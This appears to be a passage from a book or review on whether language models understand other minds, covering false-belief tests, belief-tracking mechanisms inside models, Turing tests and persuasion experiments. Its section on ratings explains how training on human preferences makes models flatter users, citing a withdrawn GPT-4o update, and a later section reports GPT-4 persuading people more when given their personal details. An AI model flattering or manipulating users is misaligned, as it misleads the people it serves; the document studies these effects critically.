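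Text records little of a speaker's tone, pauses or gaze. Writers leave out what is obvious to everyone, and they probably write more about misunderstandings than about the far more common occasions when people understood each other. During pretraining, a model sees how people responded to each other, but it never says something to a person and finds out how she reacts.

Keller and Eisenmann recount an experiment that shows how such gaps can cause errors. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a story about a character who reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn. If the bag is opaque, she will expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, but the model still often answered as though the label had fooled her. Pi and colleagues (2025) found that many such errors disappeared when they added that a person can see what is inside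 a transparent bag. The errors apparently had more to do with transparent bags than with beliefs, and people rarely have reason to write down how such bags work.

Other models generated some of the training text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six openly published models, describes pretraining with about 10 trillion tokens of this synthetic text. A model trained on it learns human habits indirectly, along with any mistakes the earlier models made.

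Language models train on far more language than a child encounters. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), from a contest to train models on child-sized amounts of language, estimates that a child encounters 24 to 84 million words by age 12. An estimate cited in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) puts the total at about 350 million by college age. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained its largest 2026 model on 33 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words by a rough rule for English of three-quarters of a word per token. That is between 300,000 and a million times what a 12-year-old has heard or read, though some of the training data is computer code. Even a public collection described by Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, began with 18.7 billion documents.

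Models seem to need this volume of text to learn much about people from words alone. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained small models on transcripts of speech around young children in 20 English-speaking families, about 2.8 million tokens in total. On a grammar test, one of these models scored 67 percent when trained on all the families together and averaged 55 percent when trained on one family at a time. On a test of everyday knowledge, which included social reasoning, every version scored about 50 percent, the same as guessing. The recordings caught only part of what each child heard, so they don't allow a fair comparison between child and model. But a child can also learn from faces, objects and how people respond to her, while a text model has to make up for lacking these, as far as it can, with more text.

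### Whether language statistics carry beliefs

An early test used GPT-3, an OpenAI model trained on more than 200 billion words, about 2,000 times as many as a ten-year-old has heard. For *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote new false-belief stories that could not have been in its training data. In one, Sean puts his book in a box and goes to the kitchen, and while he is away Anna moves the book to a basket. In the matching version, Sean watches her move it before he leaves. Each story ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". Each of the 12 stories had 16 versions, which varied the order in which the two places were mentioned but mentioned each equally often, so the model could not find the answer by counting words.

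Trott and colleagues then compared the probabilities the model gave to the two places:

log-odds = ln p(box) − ln p(basket).

If the model's predictions reflect what Sean saw, this number should be higher when he missed the move, and it was. GPT-3 favoured the right place in 74.5 percent of the passages, while people who completed the same sentences were right 82.7 percent of the time. What Sean saw still helped predict people's answers after the analysis controlled for GPT-3's log-odds, so what the model had learned from language did not fully account for those answers.

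Two details weaken the comparison. First, Trott and colleagues excluded 513 of their 1,156 participants for failing questions that checked whether they had followed the story. When the researchers kept these people in and dropped only answers that named neither place, human accuracy fell to 73.1 percent, slightly below the model's. The exclusions were planned and probably sensible, since inattentive participants' answers reveal little about human ability, but the size of the gap depends on whom the researchers excluded. The second detail affects the claim about language statistics, because OpenAI had further trained this version of GPT-3 to follow instructions. The largest version with pretraining alone got only 60.4 percent right.

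Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, repeated the test on 41 models whose parameters anyone can download, from five families, and compared them with the same human answers. After correction for the number of tests, what the character had seen reliably affected the answers of 14 models. Across all the models, letting the character watch the move cut the odds of the old place by a factor of about 4.5 (a drop of 1.5 in log-odds). The average model was right 56.4 percent of the time and the best ones 74.5 percent. OLMo 2 13B was among the best in its pretrained form, with no instruction training, so the weak result of the earlier pretrained GPT-3 no longer suggests that the ability has to come from post-training.

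The models still fell short of people. The character's knowledge changed people's answers more than it changed those of any of the 41 models, and the best model's log-odds explained about 26 percent of the variation in people's answers across passages. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with about 8 percentage points more accuracy. The amount of training text made no clear difference once model size was taken into account, but this is only weak evidence against the data-abundance hypothesis, because even the models trained on the least text had far more than any person.

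The study also found the shortcut with "thinks" in both people and models. Both were more likely to choose the mistaken place after "thinks the book is in the" than after "looks for the book in the", and the effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. So the statistics of language seem to be enough to produce the human reaction to the word "thinks", but in these models they did not produce the full human reaction to what a character has seen.

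None of the 41 was a leading model of 2026. On a newer test in *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered 92 percent of the simplest belief questions correctly. But GPT-6 Sol has had extensive post-training, so its score gives little evidence of what a model can learn from language statistics alone. The weaker open models give better evidence of that.

### Tracking beliefs inside the model

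Answers alone can't show how a model reached them, but researchers can also examine the numbers it computes along the way. A model processes text in layers. In each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, and components called attention heads update the list with information from earlier tokens. When "bat" follows "baseball", for instance, its numbers may lose information about animals.

The simplest method is to train a probe, a small program meant to extract a particular fact from these numbers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Zhu and colleagues did this in 2024 with two fairly small models given false-belief stories. One probe could recover what the character believed and another what was actually true, so the models represented the two separately. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to answer.

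Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, went further and traced how a model gets from story to answer. Their stories have two characters and two objects. Suppose Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama-3-70B, a model with 80 layers that Meta released in 2024, the process runs roughly as follows:

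1. The model tags each character, object and drink by its order in the story. Bob, the bottle and beer are each tagged as first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee as second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the tags for Carla and the cup next to the tag for the drink.
3. When the question names Carla and the cup, the model copies their tags to the end of the text. An attention head matches them with the stored tags and brings back "second drink".
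4. A further match uses "second drink" to fetch the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these matches a lookback. It works like a cloakroom ticket with two copies: one stays with the coat, and the owner uses the other to collect the coat later. This suits a program that reads a story before it receives the question.

The evidence comes from an experiment in which Prakash and colleagues copied the model's numbers at the end of the text from a second run into the first. In the second run's story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea". Copying the numbers after layer 56 changed the first run's answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases they tried, so by then the numbers already encoded the word itself. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", although Carla's cup doesn't hold beer in either story.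 This makes sense only if the copied numbers represented something like "first drink", which is beer in the original story.

The evidence so far could reflect only a record of who filled what, with no beliefs involved. Stronger evidence comes from stories that include a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which changes the right answer to what Bob believes is in Carla's cup from "unknown" to "coffee". The model produces this answer through another lookback, which retrieves information about Carla when the question is about Bob. Transplanting the numbers for that sentence and for the question together was enough to switch the answer. Here the model combines what happened with who could see it, which is the core of a false-belief task.

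The stories were very simple, however, and stated explicitly who could see whom. Prakash and colleagues analysed only cases that the model answered correctly, and with two characters they could not establish exactly what the visibility lookback retrieves. They also found the mechanism in two other models and in a separate set of stories. It is still unclear whether it operates in a novel, where a reader has to infer from a closed door that somebody missed a conversation.

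*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You et al.) suggests where such a process breaks down. The study asked questions of the form "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?", about stories in which each added person changed which event determined the answer. Average accuracy for four leading models fell from 73.5 percent with one person to 20 percent with four, and people who could not reread the stories also did badly. When the models were wrong, they had often used the event that determined the answer for a shorter chain, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks. Accuracy rose sharply when a model only had to list who saw what and an ordinary program did the lookups. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in carrying out several lookups correctly, apart from any trouble understanding the story.

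There is also some evidence about when these mechanisms form. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for finding the parts of a model behind a given behaviour, identified "belief heads" in Pythia-1B, a small model whose developers saved copies throughout pretraining. Disabling these attention heads did more damage as the model got better at questions about beliefs. The system found similar heads in the OLMo family. The questions stated people's beliefs explicitly, so answering them was easier than inferring a belief from what somebody saw. Still, the result fits the account of the loss, because nobody designed these components and they appeared while the model was learning to predict text.

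### How ratings reward agreement

After pretraining alone, a model continues text in whatever manner fits it, so it replies rudely if the conversation so far is rude. Post-training on human ratings makes its replies considerate, but the raters see only the replies, not their effects. A rater who compares two replies to a person whose marriage is failing can judge which is kinder and clearer but can't find out which would have helped.

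Flattery comes from the same source. If raters like warmth and tact, they will probably also tend to like hearing that they are right, and training has no way of separating the two. A common version of the method makes it possible to calculate how strong the effect might be. Developers first fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r such that

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

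They then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty, β, for moving away from how it behaved before. If that training fully succeeds, the odds of the model giving A and not B become

new odds = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

Suppose answer A flatters the user, answer B is otherwise just as good, and raters choose A 60 percent of the time. Suppose also that the model at first gives each answer equally often. With β = 1, training leaves it flattering people 60 percent of the time, which matches the raters' preference. With β = 0.1, a much weaker restraint, the odds of flattery are multiplied by about 58, and the model flatters people 98 percent of the time. Real training is messier, and developers can instruct raters to mark flattery down, but the calculation shows how a bias too small for any one rater to notice can become nearly a fixed habit in the model.

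OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Participants in their experiments rated the flattering answers as higher in quality, a preference that training on user ratings would pass on to a model.

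To agree with someone tactfully, a model has to infer what he thinks from how he writes. It learns to do this in pretraining, because a writer's opinions help predict his next words. Ratings then determine what the model does with the inference. They directly improve its social fluency but are a poor measure of how well it infers opinions, since it can easily please a user who has already stated his.

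### Imitating descriptions or modelling minds

A sceptic can accept all this and still say that the model only imitates descriptions of minds. It was trained on thousands of stories about people who are mistaken, and it continues a new one the way such stories go. The ethicist David Leslie similarly argues that language models combine strings of symbols according to how often they occur together, and so don't understand meaning or other people. Keller and Eisenmann reply that a simple training goal doesn't imply simple processing. Natural selection favours only survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territory and form friendships. Their reply shows that predicting text could produce a model of minds, but experiments are needed to find out whether it has.

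Children build later abilities on earlier ones. In *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child*, Luo, Li and Deng (2025) argue that language models have the later abilities without that foundation. On tests with pictures and video, OpenAI's GPT-4o came close to people at understanding intentions, which children manage at about six or seven. It failed badly at working out how a scene looks from somebody else's position, which some children can do at three, and larger models were no better at it than smaller ones. This resembles Moravec's view that social skill must rest on perception. But the failure may have more to do with spatial reasoning than with understanding minds. The pattern is also what one would expect from a learner that depends on written text, because writers constantly explain people's intentions but seldom describe how a scene looks from another position.

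A model's behaviour on one familiar test can't settle whether it understands beliefs. Trott and colleagues observed in 2022 that some people will credit a model with this understanding if it passes the tests that infants and apes take, while others will deny it whatever the model does, because it has no body or social life. Neither group needs further experiments to decide. A more useful position is that the same test may measure different things in people and in machines. If so, the question is what process produces the answers.

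The two processes should give different answers when the route to a belief changes. A person can fail to learn something because her eyes were shut, a wall was in the way or her head was turned. In the debate about apes, the philosopher Marta Halina argued that an animal that treats all such cases alike is probably responding to what they have in common, which is that the other did not see. The same test applies to models, and it can include cases that few people have written about, such as a character who forgets everything at noon. A program that computes beliefs from what a character has seen and still remembers should predict her beliefs correctly, while one that relies on how such stories usually go should give the usual ending. Ullman's transparent bag counted against GPT-3.5 on this test, though the later finding about missing physical knowledge partly weakened that evidence.

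Transplants inside the model could provide firmer evidence. If the model has a single representation of what Carla believes, changing it should alter every answer that depends on it, including where she will look, what she will tell Bob, and whether she will be surprised when she takes a sip. If the model has only learned separate patterns for separate kinds of sentence, a change that alters one answer should leave the others unchanged. Prakash and colleagues changed the model's answers about what Carla believed, but they did not test whether its predictions of her actions and feelings changed too.

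Researchers who control the training text could also pretrain one model on ordinary text and another on the same text without any stories in which somebody acts on a false belief, then give both models the story of Sally and the marble. Removing every such story would be difficult because mistaken people appear in all kinds of writing, including jokes, court reports and novels. But if the second model still predicted that Sally would look in the basket, it could not be repeating a plot from its training text.

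## What theory-of-mind tests show about language models

Most researchers give finished models the kind of written question that psychologists give to children and adults, and compare the scores, because pretraining a model without any stories about mistaken people would be slow and expensive. Several studies since 2023 have reported that models do as well as people. Critics replied with slightly altered questions that the same models got wrong, but newer models answer most of those correctly.

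### Forty false-belief tasks

The dispute began with *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023), which tested successive OpenAI models on 40 classic false-belief tasks. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40 percent, GPT-3.5 solved 90 percent and GPT-4 solved 95 percent. Kosinski compared GPT-3.5's performance to that of a seven-year-old and suggested that the ability had appeared as a by-product of better language skills.

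A model could do well on false-belief tasks with a trick, such as always naming the place where the character last left the object. The version of Kosinski's study published in 2024 made such tricks much less likely to work. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, each with eight stories. One story involved a false belief, three close variants gave the character a true belief, and the other four reversed these. A model had to answer correctly on all eight stories to pass a task. GPT-3.5 now passed only 20 percent of the tasks. GPT-4 passed 75 percent, which matched six-year-olds in earlier studies, though those children had not taken this test.

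The strict rule turns small differences in accuracy on individual stories into large differences in pass rate. If a model answers each story correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it passes a task with probability p⁸. A pass rate of 20 percent then corresponds to getting about 82 percent of the stories right, and a pass rate of 75 percent to about 96 percent. Real errors probably cluster, so these figures are rough. The rule still works, because a model that relies on the trick fails every task.

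### Changing one fact in the story

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) describes eight alterations to Kosinski's stories that changed the right answer. The transparent bag of popcorn was one. Another started from a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work, and then John comes home. Before the alteration, GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 98 percent probability that John thinks the cat is in the basket.

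Ullman then changed the story so that the cat starts on top of the basket, Mark moves it to the top of the box, and John looks around the room when he returns. The cat is now in plain view, so John should know that it is on the box. GPT-3.5 still assigned a 97 percent probability to John thinking that the cat was on the basket, and 74 percent to him looking for it there.

The most damaging alteration changed only the person in the question. Both men come back, and the question is where Mark thinks the cat is. Mark moved it out of the basket himself, but GPT-3.5 gave the basket a 99 percent probability. Ullman also found that one of his own results had depended on a stray double space, which switched the model's answer from popcorn to chocolate.

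Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average. If a program gets a hundred small multiplications right but cannot do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. This is a good argument against crediting GPT-3.5 with a general method, but it doesn't establish what caused the errors. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) identified missing knowledge about transparent containers as a common cause. That may explain the errors about bags, but it can't explain the error about Mark, who needed only to remember what he had done.

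Most of these failures have since disappeared. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories for seven of the eight alterations because Ullman's originals might have been in newer models' training data. They tested GPT-5 from OpenAI, R1 from DeepSeek, Grok-3-mini from xAI and Claude from Anthropic. All four can write out their reasoning before answering, an ability that developers strengthen with feedback on answers that can be checked. On five of the alterations, Claude scored 100 percent with reasoning switched on and 70 percent with it switched off. The other three models scored between 85 and 90 percent.

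The models still failed two alterations, both of which leave the moved object visible, either inside a transparent container or on top of something. Every model scored zero on both, except that GPT-5 got half marks for the transparent container. In one story, Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude listed these events correctly in its reasoning, but labelled the story a classic false-belief task and wrongly concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

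De Haan and colleagues think a reader has to picture the room to see why this is wrong. The familiar plot may instead override the detail that matters. Adding a sentence saying that Adu can see the flower would help separate the two explanations. Each alteration had only two questions, and all the models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so this failure may not last either.

### Irony, tact and emotions

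In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues gave language models and 1,907 people a broader set of tests, which also covered hints, irony and faux pas. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and did better than people on irony and other non-literal remarks, but did badly on faux pas stories. In one, a visitor calls a friend's curtains horrible without knowing that the friend has just bought them. GPT-4 recognised that the remark was hurtful but did not answer whether the visitor knew the curtains were new, because the story did not specify this.

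When Strachan and colleagues asked whether the speaker more likely knew or did not know, GPT-4 answered correctly. On the original question, it had answered too cautiously and not stated an inference it could make. Meta's Llama 2 had scored above people on that question, but the follow-up showed that it tended to say, whatever the story was, that the speaker did not know, which happened to match the answer key. The original scores had therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order.

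Many of Strachan's items came from published tests, so GPT-4 had probably seen some of them in training. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by writing new questions, and GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on every type of task. This suggests that memorisation had raised its scores on Strachan's items. But memorisation cannot explain most of its success, because a model that had only memorised answers would have had to guess on the new questions.

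Models also do well on tests of emotional intelligence. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six models five standard tests, with questions such as what someone in a described situation would feel or how best to calm an upset colleague. The models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for the people in the studies that originally validated the tests. The scores come from separate studies, and choosing the approved response from a list is easier than producing it in a quarrel, but a gap of 25 points is hard to attribute to these differences alone. Models evidently know a great deal about how people feel in situations described to them.

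### Beliefs about beliefs

Adults can follow what one person thinks another person thinks, and sometimes go several layers deeper. Winnie Street and colleagues tested this ability with seven handwritten stories and 70 true-or-false statements about the characters' mental states. They reported that GPT-4 did as well as adults overall and better on the most deeply nested statements.

A sentence can name many people without requiring a reader to track their beliefs separately. Suppose Amy and Ben watch someone put a cake in a cupboard. Ben leaves, and Amy moves the cake to the fridge. Amy now believes the cake is in the fridge, but she thinks Ben believes it is still in the cupboard. If Ben had stayed to watch, she would think he also believed it was in the fridge, and a reader could answer questions about either belief correctly just by reporting where the cake was.

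You and colleagues turned this observation into a measure. For a question that names k people, let s₁ be the latest event that settles what the first person believes, s₂ the latest event that settles what the first thinks the second believes, and so on up to s_k. The effective order of the question is

r = the number of different events among s₁, s₂, …, s_k.

For the question about Amy and Ben, r is 2 if Ben leaves and 1 if he stays.

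By this measure, none of the statements at Street's three highest levels is as deep as its wording suggests. For 10 of the 21 true statements with three or more layers, the story stated the nested belief outright. These figures are a little uncertain because, in the analysis by You and colleagues, a language model labeled the events in Street's stories. The data for Hi-ToM, another popular test, are firmer because a program generated its stories and logged the events. Only 3 of its 120 questions about four people's beliefs had an effective order of four. In 85 percent, the right answer matched the answer to a shorter question or the object's real location.

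On the new questions that You and colleagues wrote, where the effective order always equals the number of people in the story, GPT-6 Sol was right 32.5 percent of the time with four people. Twenty human participants were right 6.7 percent of the time, but 41.7 percent on control questions of the same length that allowed shortcuts. The participants had to answer from memory while the models had the story in front of them, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol is better at reasoning about nested beliefs. But the gap between the participants' two scores shows that people, like models, owe part of their apparent skill to questions that allow shortcuts.

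The scores also depend heavily on whether a model can reason before it answers and on the format of the answer. Letting the four leading models reason first roughly tripled their average on the questions about four people, to about 60 percent. On the same 900 questions, Claude Opus 5.5 got 34 percent right when it had to write the answer and 92 percent when it could choose from seven options. GPT-6 Sol's score barely changed, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 36 to 30 percent. Options can help a model eliminate wrong answers or can mislead it, so a ranking of models on nested beliefs means little unless the reader knows the format.

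### From what someone knows to what she will do

The tests so far mostly reward a model for saying what someone thinks or feels. In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can use that information. They had language models write short everyday stories and kept 1,147 that all three human checkers had approved. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The first question is whether Mary is likely to know about the mould. The second is whether she will pay or report the mould. The model is then told that she paid, and the third question is whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 percent.

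| Model | What the person knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o's 15 percent is far worse than guessing, which means it kept making the same mistake of judging people by facts that only the reader had. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, and it gave the same answer when it reasoned step by step.

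The questions may exaggerate the problem. Buying mouldy crisps is a bad idea whatever Mary knew, so a model could fairly treat "reasonable" as a question about the purchase rather than about her. Writers also seldom mention mould unless a character will find it, so a model trained on stories may predict that Mary will. But Gu and colleagues report that people answered the three types of question more consistently than models did, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

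Defenders of the models can point out that the ability often appears with a little help. When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what the person knew, it predicted her behaviour correctly 97 percent of the time and judged it correctly 84 percent of the time. With the same reminder, GPT-4o reached 83 percent on behaviour but only 42 percent on judgement.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested how much of this gap could be closed in three fairly small open models. Llama-3.1-8B recognised what people knew in 99.4 percent of cases but predicted their behaviour correctly in only 28.9 percent. A reminder raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2 percent, and a few steps of extra training on an answered question from the same scenario raised it to 69.7 percent. Giving the model examples of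 answered questions improved its predictions about as much, but its accuracy at judging behaviour fell from 26 to 14 percent. If the examples had taught it a general rule about acting on beliefs, both prediction and judgement should have improved.

The two studies also report different scores for the unaided model. Gu and colleagues measured Llama-3.1-8B at 54.6 percent on judgement, twice the figure Saxena and colleagues found on the same benchmark. Differences in how researchers pose and score the questions can apparently affect scores as much as differences between models.

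In a 2024 position paper, Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued that theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken for language models. They distinguished literal theory of mind, predicting what others think or do, from functional theory of mind, adapting one's own actions accordingly. A person who can say that Mary doesn't know about the mould will normally also expect her to pay, so a test for people can ask only what she knows. SimpleToM shows that the same assumption is unsafe for models. But the reminders show that a model may be able to use a belief even when it fails to do so.

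### Games that require a model of the other player

A game can test functional theory of mind directly because players' scores depend on how they play. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used two such games. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. People and models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that learned from their choices and accounted for how its own choices would change what they expected.

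GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human players. GPT-4.1 earned roughly a third less than people did, and shirked in 95 percent of rounds. When Sohail and colleagues made it predict the employer's choice before making its own, it earned about as much as people. Thinking about the opponent may have helped GPT-4.1, since its predictions were better than chance. But the same prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's earnings by more than half, even though Gemini's predictions were worse than chance, so some of the benefit probably came from the models varying their choices more.

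The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with the moves renamed as letters because models are biased toward some of the usual names. Each opponent was a program with a fixed depth of reasoning. A level 0 player does not reason about its opponent's thinking, a level 1 player tries to beat level 0, and a level 2 player tries to beat level 1. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. People's scores fell slightly as the opponents became more sophisticated, while GPT-5's rose.

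Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 had advantages over people. The models received a written record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had three seconds to choose and had to rely on memory. A system that is good at finding patterns could use that record to do well against a rule-following program without attributing beliefs to it. The result is still hard to reconcile with the view that models can only repeat familiar stories, because GPT-5 had to adjust to a new opponent.

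Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested cooperation instead, using Schelling points, which are choices that people make because they expect others to make them too. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if they pick the same word without communicating. Suppose one is a tailor, the other is a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on who knows what:

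- If each knows the other's profession, both should pick "stitches", which suits both.
- If only the tailor knows the other's profession, both should pick "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of sewing.
- If neither knows, both should pick "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either profession.

Of the 14 models, only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated in nearly every game of the first two kinds. Most of the others coordinated in 20 to 30 percent of games when only one player knew the other's profession. When neither knew, almost every model failed, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. In their written reasoning, the models often assumed that the other player had knowledge it lacked or would share their associations.

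These results are weaker evidence than they look. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios, so it may have done well partly because the word associations were its own. Rocca and colleagues also have no human scores yet, so it is unclear how many of the failures are mistakes. The third answer, for example, is debatable, because a tailor who knows nothing about the other player might sensibly choose "stitches", which is linked to two of the other words. The errors about what the other player knows are stronger evidence, because the prompt stated those facts.

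### What a passed test proves

Kosinski argued that either the standard tests are valid and models that pass them have theory of mind, or the tests are not valid and psychologists need to re-examine what they have been measuring in children. Ullman rejected both options. He argued that people judge minds by both behaviour and what they know of the process behind it. A child who passes has seen orders of magnitude less text than a model, so the child is much less likely to be matching a remembered pattern. He added that publishing a large set of altered stories would only give developers material to train on.

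The defenders' best reply is that critics should not keep changing the standard. People use shortcuts too, and fail when researchers remove them, as the nested questions showed. Keller and Eisenmann suggest that theory of mind varies even among people, so a system that learns about the world differently may have a different form of it. A search for failures can also mislead. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes ExploreToM, a program that generates difficult stories and lowered GPT-4o's accuracy almost to chance. This result proves that such stories exist, but it is weak evidence of how often a user would meet one.

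Both sides are partly right because they use the tests for different purposes. New questions and a fair human comparison are enough to show whether a model can answer ordinary written questions about people, and the leading models have passed tests of that kind. Relying on a model in an unfamiliar situation also requires knowing how it gets its answers, which determines where it will go wrong. Ullman's scepticism is reasonable for this second purpose, but he was too pessimistic about the first, since he expected theory of mind to come from adding purpose-built components to language models rather than from more training on language.

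### What the scores mean for Moravec's forecast

Models can now identify what people in written stories know, feel and mean about as well as adults can, more than a decade before the earliest date Moravec gave. They are less reliable at predicting what people will do, which he also counted as part of social skill. GPT-5 scored 64 percent on SimpleToM's questions about behaviour, although the older o1-preview had scored 84 percent. At least for text, his forecast was therefore wrong about understanding people as well as about social fluency, but less wrong about predicting behaviour.

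The failures that remain do not clearly support the evolutionary-age argument. Models' trouble recognizing that someone can see a flower in plain view fits that argument and the data-abundance hypothesis equally well, because noticing what others can see is an ancient skill, and writers rarely explain that people see what is in front of them. Trouble with deeply nested beliefs is harder for the evolutionary-age argument to explain. Talking about what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks can't be older than language, so the argument predicts that it should be easy for machines. Without time to reason, it is very hard for them, as it is for people, and there is probably little writing to learn it from.

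Most of these tests concentrate on beliefs, so they can't show whether models are worse at the older skill of understanding goals. They also leave out much of what Moravec had in mind, because in a written story the author has already picked out the fact that Sally left the room, whereas someone who is there has to notice it.

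## How well models converse, persuade and plan to influence people

In conversation, a speaker has to work out from a few remarks what the other person knows and wants, then say something that suits or persuades them. Researchers have tested language models on this with tens of thousands of people. The models did very well at much of it, but some of their success required very little understanding of the person they were talking to.

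### Passing for a person

The Loebner Prize contests followed a test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A machine passes the Turing test if judges who exchange typed messages with it and with a person cannot reliably tell which is which.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test with 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Judges had five minutes to message a person and a program side by side. The plain prompt was an instruction to convince the judge that the language model was human. A longer prompt added the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, some judges met ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows fixed rules. The table shows how often judges took the program for the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

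| Program | Plain prompt | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | – |
| ELIZA (no prompt) | 23% | – |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human, over the real person, almost three times in four. They weren't simply guessing, since they usually spotted ELIZA. The researchers deserve part of the credit, because they chose the persona after trying five prompts on seven models. The plain prompt gave GPT-4.5 the same goal and left it free to invent such a character, but it apparently did not identify what a judge would find human.

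*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) tested a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, with less help. The model received the same instructions as the human players and wrote its own prompt, though the software also told it how long its answers should be, to match the human's. The game was in Finnish and had no time limit. At the end, 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 chose the model, and 3 were too unsure to count. This is a weaker pass than the American one because, with only 36 judges, the result is also compatible with a true success rate of about two in three for the judges.

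Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the model would fail, because there is much less Finnish than English to train on and everyday Finnish differs a lot from written Finnish. Their prediction resembles a simple form of the data-abundance hypothesis, in which a model's social skill in a language depends on how much of that language it has read. The result counts against this form, but not against the idea that a model learns about people mainly from English and applies it in Finnish.

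Everyday language misled the Finnish judges. When they went by slang, grammar or a missing comma, their wrong verdicts outnumbered the right ones by 35 percentage points. They probably did better when they tested for known quirks of language models. In the American games, most judges made small talk, but the few who said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions were right most often. In an earlier test by Segersven and Arminen, the model got the facts and slang of rock climbing right but was unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training.

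Speech is harder for machines to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test for spoken conversation, judges took the best English-speaking system for a person 37.8 percent of the time, compared with 86.7 percent for real speakers.

Passing a text-based Turing test is good evidence that a model is socially fluent. It is much weaker evidence that the model can read people, because the judge asks the questions and the model only has to sound like a person. Changing someone's mind seems to require more.

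### Contests of persuasion

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another participant or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Half of the opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after a debate of about ten minutes.

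When GPT-4 had six personal details about a participant, the odds of that participant moving towards its side were 81 percent higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. Without the details, GPT-4's advantage was 22 percent, which could easily be chance, and human opponents gained nothing measurable from having them. GPT-4 may have inferred from the details which arguments would appeal to each participant, but the experiment doesn't establish that the details helped it. The original article reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with them than without (p = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) traced that figure to a calculation error and replaced it with p = 0.07.

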